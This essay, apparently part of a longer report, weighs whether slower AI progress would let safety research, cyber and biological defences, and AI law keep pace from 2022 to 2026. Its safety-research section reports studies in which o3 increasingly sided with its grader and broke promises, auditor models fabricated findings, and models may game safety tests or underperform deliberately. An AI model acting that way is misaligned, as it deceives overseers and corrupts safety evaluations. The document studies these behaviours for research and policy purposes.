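It is unclear whether the productivity of safety research depends more on having capable AI to study or on having time to study it. Amodei believes current models make alignment research far more productive than it was in 2023, and calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". One recent finding supports his view, since researchers could hardly have made it by studying weaker models.

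*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to aim for whatever is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work during training. This is hard to detect because a model that aims for a high score and a model that aims to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Telling the model what the grader rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a capable model may recognise the instruction as a test and change its behaviour.

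The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed what the model believed. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

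| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. In 14 coding tests, the model also sided increasingly with the grader over users and developers as training went on. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. This suggests training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

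Researchers studying only GPT-3 could not have learned this. But the finding appeared in July 2026, more than a year after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. If researchers are still making basic discoveries about a model that old, a slowdown would not leave them short of things to study. Access may matter more than time or capability, since the experiment needed saved versions of o3 that only OpenAI had.

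Some related work doesn't need advanced AI. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to work out when reinforcement learning should favour seeking reward over doing a task well without thinking about reward. It predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, presumably because thinking about the grader can help with almost any task, while a trick specific to one task helps only with that task.

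*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. In the first experiment, a simple program is trained to choose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depends only on the quality of the action, but training also makes traits more common if they happen to go with good actions and rarer if they go with bad ones. Further experiments test the equation on small language models.

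On 3 December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The paper sets out a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several real training pipelines. If developers knew which pressure produced reward-seeking, they could change the training instead of trying to correct the finished model.

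Capable models seem to have been most useful for showing researchers which problems to work on. Once researchers know what to look for, they can do much of the remaining work on small models or on paper, and an extra year helps that work more than a stronger model would. This is a reason to expect a pause now to be productive, but it doesn't show how productive in Gan's sense, because none of these studies measures how much the research lowered the chance of a catastrophe.

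### AI that does safety research

Better models could also raise safety productivity by doing the research themselves. Developers already use AI auditors to question new models in many situations and look for hidden or unwanted behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to do this. They gave other models hidden instructions that made those models behave badly, and rewarded Haiku for good investigations. After training, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, ahead of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.0, and rarely reported bad behaviour in models that had none.

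The first two attempts failed because Haiku learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang fixed this by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and including models with nothing hidden.

In the training that worked, Rosu and Wang knew which models had hidden bad behaviours and what those behaviours were, because they had planted them. Nobody has this information about a new frontier model. If reinforcement learning makes AIs that do research aim to satisfy their grader, they may produce safety results that convince the people checking them but are wrong. Developers would then overestimate how much a month of delay had improved safety.

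*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan by the research organisation Transluce to train an AI system on a large collection of experiments on another model. People could then ask the system whether that model deliberately underperforms on tests or has an aim it would deny. The system would have to turn each question into something testable and supply evidence that people had good reason to trust.

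A tool like this could shorten months of safety research to days, but it would lower the risk only if safety research sped up more than capability research did. A pause on capability research would ensure this, because the company could put all its AI researchers to work on safety. This is the best argument for pausing late, but it holds only if the company can trust those AI researchers.

### Whether the lessons last

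Gan's 8.3% reduction applies to the hazard of every later system, so research that makes only today's AI safer counts for less. If half of safety knowledge becomes useless as AI advances through takeoff, an immediate one-year pause lowers the risk by 44 points instead of 60. Apollo Research changed its research programme because of this problem. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", and prioritises studying how dangerous behaviour develops as training grows.

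Results don't always carry over even between models of the same period. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may be specific to o3. A single failed replication can't distinguish between these explanations, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning inevitably produces reward-seeking.

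Remedies can also work less well on newer models. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved its behaviour in situations it had not been trained on. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a small open OpenAI model but got much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room for improvement. If so, the method may still work on stronger AI, but researchers would have to keep producing better data.

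A method could also appear to carry over when it hasn't. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may do well on safety tests because it predicts that the tester will reward good behaviour. Training it not to misbehave might only teach it what graders want in that situation. Safety productivity could therefore fall as AI becomes more capable, whereas the argument for late pauses depends on it rising.

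Safety research can also speed AI up. Training on human feedback began partly as a way to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also made ChatGPT more useful. The AI Futures Project thinks most research will advance both safety and capability, so a regulator would find it very hard to tell the two kinds of work apart. It roughly assumes that a company using 25% of its computing power for safety would advance capability as much as it would by using another 5% for capability research.

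Gan tests the same ratio of one to five, in which a fifth of safety work advances AI. This reduces the benefit of a year's pause only from about 55 points to 49, because most of the danger is still ahead when a pause comes early in takeoff, and the knowledge gained outweighs the unintended progress. The ratio has a much larger effect on the rule that slows a company down to keep its monthly hazard under a limit. That rule lowers the total risk by 10 points if safety research has no effect on capability, but raises it by 24 points at the one-to-five ratio.

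Developers could start to measure how long safety lessons last by applying a method that worked on one generation of models, unchanged, to the next and publishing how much of the improvement remained. They would need to test what the model does when it believes the grader rewards something other than safe behavior, as in the o3 experiment, because a model that behaves safely only to get a high score could pass an ordinary safety test.

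## Whether defences in cybersecurity and biosecurity keep up

Safety research can make a company's own models harder to misuse, but hospitals, banks and governments also have to defend themselves against models that somebody else controls. Cyberattackers used AI widely enough in 2026 to give some evidence of whether defenders can keep up. There is much less evidence about biosecurity, where a single failure could do far more harm.

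### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

To fix a software flaw, someone has to find it, a programmer has to write a patch, the software's maker has to distribute the patch, and every user has to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The patch can help attackers do this, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed.

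AI has sped up the first two steps most. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described the effect a year later (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He said big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

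Installing patches is slower, because people have to decide when a system can safely go offline and then check that the patch hasn't broken anything. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks this is why AI currently helps attackers more. An attacker's AI gets immediate feedback on whether an exploit has worked, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. Defenders have to change systems that people are using, and a faulty patch can shut down a company's network as thoroughly as an attack. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. He would start by automating low-risk work, such as summarising reports of new threats.

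Old equipment is even harder to secure because its maker may have stopped writing patches for it. The owner then has to replace or disconnect it, which depends more on budgets than on programming. NCSC's *Cyber chief* says "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now uncover.

### Days to attack, weeks to repair

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. Organisations take much longer to repair flaws. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they fully repaired only about 54% of the serious flaws it tracked in firewalls and similar internet-facing devices, and took a median of 32 days.

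The two studies cover different flaws, so subtracting 5 days from 32 gives only a rough idea of how long attackers have. Most of the 32 days pass after a patch exists. If AI cut the time to write a patch from ten days to one, customers would get it nine days sooner but could still take a month to install it. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. Going from 32 days to 12 hours, for example, would mean patching 64 times as fast.

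### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Security flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, strained all four steps in October. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers had found several bugs in 2024 that looked worrying but impossible to exploit, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to use two flaws to take over servers. The team told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The foundation spent months getting patches to the largest web hosts before releasing them publicly on 21 October.

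Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempt to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws to 17 October, four days before the public patch. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses trying to exploit them in the first five days. It did not find the mass exploitation of websites that many security experts had expected, because no public exploit worked reliably against an ordinary PHP server.

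Few break-ins were confirmed. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) says the security firm GreyNoise had seen six by 29 October. Another firm, Dream, described a suspected Chinese group that listed about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them down to 240 targets and broke into 24, including two that appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated network. Dream found traces of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and of two Chinese AI models. Most of the 24 break-ins took place on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patch came out and before the 29 October deadline the US government had given its agencies to install it.

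Many owners were not ready to install the patches. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to check that it had worked. Cran's *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619* (2026) found that 73.5% of the PHP services that disclose their version were running a version too old to get a new release. That figure probably overstates the problem, since careful operators tend to hide their version number and some suppliers issue their own fixes for old versions. Firewalls and phone systems often contain PHP too, and their owners have to wait for the manufacturer to supply a fix.

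Whittaker says the feared wave of attacks did not come because the flaws were hard to exploit and stayed largely secret while the biggest hosts installed their patches. The difficulty of exploiting them was luck, and faster AI progress makes secrecy less dependable. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that somebody else finds a given flaw. A flaw that has to stay secret for four months then has about an 8% chance of being found too early. If better AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the four-month chance rises to 59%. The attempt on 17 October suggests that somebody had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

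PHP is also short of maintainers. Its foundation receives more and more bug reports, but the number of contributors has hardly changed. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same line of attack.

### The rise in attacks since September

For most of 2026, software makers issued patches at record rates without a matching rise in attacks. But on 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with programs that security professionals had designed to test their own networks. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected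 in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that US officials believe attackers also used it against the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting the same kinds of weaknesses as before, but using AI to search for them faster and more thoroughly. A forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. The agency thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks. That is encouraging, but many organisations had years to adopt these practices and didn't, so they may not do so now.

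Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). It had received 303 in all of September, or about 10 a day, and 1,256 in the whole of the previous financial year. The PHP patch can't have caused the surge, since it came out five days after the count ended.

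Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's count doesn't separate them from the rest. One attack on a cloud provider can also lead many of its customers to file reports, so attacks may have risen less than fivefold. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* gives a plausible explanation for why Japan suffered so badly: foreign criminals used to struggle to write convincing Japanese, and AI has removed that obstacle.

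On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). No reported attack in the autumn came close to a catastrophe, but attackers were mostly using models well behind the best ones.

A test by Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that stronger AI models can break into networks that weaker ones can't. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the institute spent five months building a simulated company network that followed many good security practices and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, the weakest of three OpenAI models released between July and November, never broke in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, at a median cost of $168.

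No security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The NCSC therefore warns against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Still, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* tells all organisations to reconsider their risks. The agency expects open models, which trail the best ones by four to six months, to reach comparable ability during 2027.

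### Whether defenders win in the end

Many security researchers expect AI to favour defenders eventually. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and its maker can search for them before releasing it. Once everyone has installed a fix, the flaw is useless to attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders made good use of earlier automated tools for finding flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, describe a pattern in which growing investment on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. A small calculation illustrates it. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders have equally good AI that finds each flaw with probability p. Each side searches independently, and a share i of computers get each patch. On an average computer, the number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is

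100 × p × (1 − p × i).

| Share of flaws each side can find | Usable flaws if every computer gets the patches | Usable flaws if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If everyone installs patches, the danger rises as AI improves and then almost disappears. If only half do, it keeps rising, because better AI gives attackers a nearly complete list of flaws to use against the other half. The calculation slightly overstates the danger, because similar AI models tend to find the same flaws and defenders can sometimes block an attack without a patch. But it shows that the case for long-run optimism depends on people installing patches, which is the step AI speeds up least.

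It also shows the value of giving defenders better models first. If attackers can find 50% of the flaws, raising the share defenders can find from 50% to 90% reduces the number of usable flaws from 25 to 5 when everyone installs patches, but only from 37.5 to 27.5 when half do.

AI companies have started programmes of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a few dozen organisations that build or maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives fewer restrictions to security professionals who verify their identity. At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws its model had found were still unpatched. Some of that was inevitable so soon after finding them, but a list of unpatched flaws is dangerous if somebody steals it.

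If open models are four to six months behind, early access gives defenders roughly that long before anyone can use a similar model without restrictions. A well-run software company can fix its products in that time, but a water utility cannot replace control equipment that it expected to last 20 years.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, is also slow to repair. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses their models had helped to find. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings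 and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Outsiders can't check the assurance about the threat while the details remain secret. Secrecy is sensible if it gives people time to replace the weak methods, but replacement can take decades. In 2005, researchers published a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. The US standards agency, NIST, has told organisations to stop using it by the end of 2030. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they know how, and replacing the encryption method later can't protect those messages.

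In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She is probably right that a pause by two American companies would not keep a weakness secret long enough to replace a standard. A pause could still be useful for a few months if governments and software makers used that time to start the replacement.

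### Detecting outbreaks and making vaccines

Biological defence also begins with detection. The World Health Organization learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, after the new coronavirus had probably been spreading for weeks. If an outbreak doubles every week, catching it four weeks earlier means facing a sixteenth as many cases. Health agencies now look for signs of disease in wastewater and hospital samples. AI can help analyse the results, but somebody still has to pay for the laboratories and collect the samples every week, even in years without an outbreak.

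Vaccine design is already very fast. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its US government partners settled on a vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. American regulators authorised Moderna's vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence appeared. If AI had produced the design instantly, it would still have taken 340 days. Most of the time went on making doses, giving them to tens of thousands of volunteers and waiting to see who fell ill.

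Britain was the first to authorise a fully tested vaccine, the one from Pfizer and BioNTech, after 326 days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days, and the G7 endorsed the goal in 2021. The plan relies on doing much of the work before an outbreak. Researchers would develop and test prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, and governments would keep trial sites and factories ready. Barnsley and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimate that vaccines within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths. With more manufacturing capacity and stronger health systems, their estimate rises to about 11 million.

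Manufacturing was fastest where a suitable factory already existed, since a new one usually takes years. BioNTech bought a plant in Marburg, Germany, in autumn 2020 and started making vaccine there in February 2021. At the end of 2021, more than a year after the first authorisation, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Governments can also cut back their preparations for reasons unrelated to AI. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the kind that Moderna and BioNTech had made so quickly. Slower AI progress would give governments more time, but they would still have to use it to prepare.

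### Screening DNA orders

Governments can also make a biological attack harder to carry out. Companies that make DNA to order can check each customer's identity and compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences. Many do this screening voluntarily, but a buyer can look for a company that doesn't. In 2024 the US government adopted rules requiring researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise the rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025.

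Screening resembles cybersecurity in that companies can update the software. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that AI design tools could weaken screening. They confidentially told the makers of the screening software, and the two groups spent about ten months developing and distributing a fix before Microsoft published the finding in 2025. This was a success, but ten months is longer than the best AI models' lead over open ones.

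### How much AI helps novices

Someone who wants to misuse biology needs practical skill as well as information, and studies of how much AI helps with each have reached different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to do harmless laboratory work either with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results suggests that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.7 to 2.6.

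The effect was much larger for work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores to compare. Practical skill therefore still seemed to be an important barrier in 2025. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so neither can show that the barrier is still as high.

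AI companies have added safeguards without waiting for clear evidence that their models help people make biological weapons. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone trying to make one. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies use automated filters to block dangerous requests and answers, but open models have no lasting protection of this kind.

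### The same pace, different strains

The response lag formula shows how much more a given pace of AI progress strains slow defences:

| Response | Time taken | Growth if AI capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median repair of an internet-facing device | 32 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| CEPI's goal for a vaccine | 100 days | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
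| First authorised COVID-19 vaccine | 326 days | 2.9 times | 6.4 times |

Cybersecurity looks manageable by this measure, but attackers are fast too. At $168 an attempt, attacking a thousand companies would cost $168,000, and the attacker would need only a few successes to profit. Biological attackers face many of the same physical delays as defenders, but AI could quickly give them some of the knowledge they lack, while a vaccine trial would still take months.

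A company can usually restore its files from a backup after a break-in, and other companies can learn from what happened. But nobody can recall a virus once it has begun to spread, so biological defences have to be ready before the first serious attack. Slower AI progress is therefore more valuable for biosecurity, even though the damage has appeared first in cybersecurity.

### When slower progress would help

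Slower progress helps defenders most when they already know what to do and need time to do it. Companies can replace old firewalls and governments can stockpile masks without better AI models. In the calculation above, an extra year in which attackers and defenders can both find 50% of flaws would reduce the number of usable flaws from 37.5 towards 25 if the share of patched computers rose from half to nearly all. If owners do nothing, the year only gives attackers longer to use the flaws they have found.

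When defenders lack knowledge, delaying better AI models would withhold something valuable from them. Old software may contain thousands of flaws that only a better model could find. Withholding that model from everyone may do defenders little harm, because a flaw is harmless while nobody can find it. The harm is much greater if a hostile government already has an equally good model. Natural disease outbreaks, by contrast, happen whether or not anyone has a better model, so delaying a vaccine or an early-warning system could lead to deaths even if there were no attackers.

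Who slows down also matters. If only the leading companies slowed down, open models could catch up, and defenders would lose the head start of four to six months that early access gives them. If they instead kept developing new models but waited longer to release them publicly, defenders could have a longer head start, though the danger of losing control of AI would remain.

Another approach is to build protective technology first, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. The most durable protections work against threats that nobody has identified yet. For example, better ventilation removes many kinds of germs from the air, so building owners can install it before anyone knows which disease is coming.

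Some programming languages rule out common mistakes in handling memory. Google began writing more of the new code for its Android phone system in such languages, and the share of Android's security flaws that came from memory mistakes fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. AI could now translate old code into these languages much faster than people can, but the owners of old equipment would still have to install the new version.

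## Whether safety work and law kept up from 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, no leading AI company had published a policy for catastrophic risks, and no government had an institute for testing advanced AI. Both now exist, as do several laws and a small group of outside evaluators. Whether this counts as keeping up depends on the measure, which could be the effort people put into safety, the time between a danger and a working safeguard, or the risk that remains.

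Safety work has grown, but probably more slowly than AI. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese estimated that the number of people working full time on technical AI safety rose from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025. If computing power tripled every year, as Kwa says, it grew 27-fold over the same three years. A model trained with 27 times as much computing power doesn't need 27 times as many people to study it, so we can't tell from these figures how many researchers would be enough.

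Response times vary widely. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological misuse already in place. But those protections don't cover open models, which catch up within months, so the world's remaining risk can rise even when a safeguard arrives on time.

No AI catastrophe has happened, but that is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of four years without one would still have been 66%, and for most of that time AI was much weaker than it is now. Smaller harms have become more common. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Wider use and more press coverage would raise that number even if AI became no more dangerous.

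### Four years side by side

The times in the middle column are METR's estimates of the time horizon at 50% reliability.

| Date | Capability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT: about half a minute | The EU is negotiating its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4: about 5 minutes | An open letter calls for a six-month pause, which no leading developer adopts |
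| July to December 2023 | GPT-4 remains the leading model | Voluntary commitments in the US, rules in China, a US executive order, a British testing institute, the first company frameworks |
| August to September 2024 | o1-preview, an early reasoning model: about 20 minutes | The EU AI Act becomes law, and California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| January to February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: about an hour | President Trump revokes the executive order |
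| August to September 2025 | GPT-5: about 3 hours | EU rules for general-purpose models begin, and California's governor signs SB 53 |
| January to February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours | SB 53 takes effect |
| April to August 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview strains METR's tests, and OpenAI's agents break into outside companies | Illinois passes an audit law, and the EU can start enforcing its rules for general-purpose models |
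| September to December 2026 | Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before | Six companies sign a White House accord and agree to hire outside auditors |

Governments and companies kept up fairly well in 2023, when GPT-4 remained among the most capable models for most of the year, but less well afterwards. Between September 2024 and February 2026, the time horizon grew about 36-fold, while the United States dropped its main federal rules and California replaced a strict bill with a milder one.

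### How long the laws took

China moved first, publishing draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and bringing them into force by August. Many public chatbots must pass a security assessment, but the rules don't apply to models that a company keeps internal. Zeng and colleagues also list China's labelling rules for AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025, and two versions of a non-binding national safety framework.

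President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which lasted less than 15 months, required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, less than seven months after its introduction. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut those models down and, from January 2026, hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by size and ignored how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers but doesn't require audits.

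Other states have since gone further. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits start in 2028, two years after those in SB 1047 would have. The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws, but in July AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* listed the plan as not yet enacted.

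The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators added these rules during negotiations. They began to apply in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Jordan Mills, 2026) describes a delay to a different part of the act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Companies now have until December 2027 to comply with that part.

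That delay only slightly weakens protection against loss of control, because the rules for the most capable models stayed on schedule. It matters more for gradual erosion, because the postponed duties include human oversight of decisions about people's jobs and loans.

| Rule | Proposed | In effect | Months from proposal | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 9 |
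| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 32 |
| California's frontier AI law, counting from SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 | 37 |
| EU enforcement of those general-purpose rules | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | 44 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 49 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | 60 |

During California's 23 months, the longest time horizon rose almost 60-fold, from about 5 minutes to nearly 5 hours. Using the lower bound of METR's estimate for the later model, the increase would still be more than 20-fold.

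A law can also be out of date by the time it takes effect. Biden's order, SB 1047 and SB 53 all set the threshold for the most powerful models at 10^26 training operations. That seemed sensible in 2023, when no known model had reached it, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. SB 53 still covers a company that has trained one model above the threshold, but some duties, such as publishing a report on each new frontier model, apply only to models that are themselves above it.

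### The White House accord

The federal government returned to the subject after OpenAI disclosed the July break-ins. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only a start.

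The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for internal controls and board reviews are due in January. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

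Getting from the first disclosure to an auditor in five months would be fast compared with the laws above. But seven companies promised the Biden White House in July 2023 that outsiders would help test their models before release, and eight more joined them that September. Three years later, the federal government was still relying on promises. It has also kept some of its work private. A separate executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, and on 9 September ARI (2026), an advocacy group, was still asking the president to publish the details.

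International commitments have weakened. The first AI summit, in Britain in 2023, focused on safety, while the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stressed voluntary, industry-led measures, according to MeriTalk. The American delegation there rejected global governance of AI altogether, as the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records. But the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July.

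### Company frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI followed with its own framework in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In these frameworks, the companies list dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describe the protections they will have in place if a model acquires those abilities. A company can write such a framework much faster than a legislature can pass a law, and can also change it faster.

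In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised in its first policy to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, arguing that pausing on its own would achieve little while its competitors continued, as TIME reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). That argument may well be right, but it means the promise failed in the situation it was written for. In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports.

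Anthropic's policy of July 2026 includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A threshold gives poor warning when it is this hard to tell whether it has been met, especially when the company that would have to act on it also does the measuring.

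### Outside reviews

In 2022, METR had no regular role in checking companies' safety claims. In October 2025 it published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside those companies.

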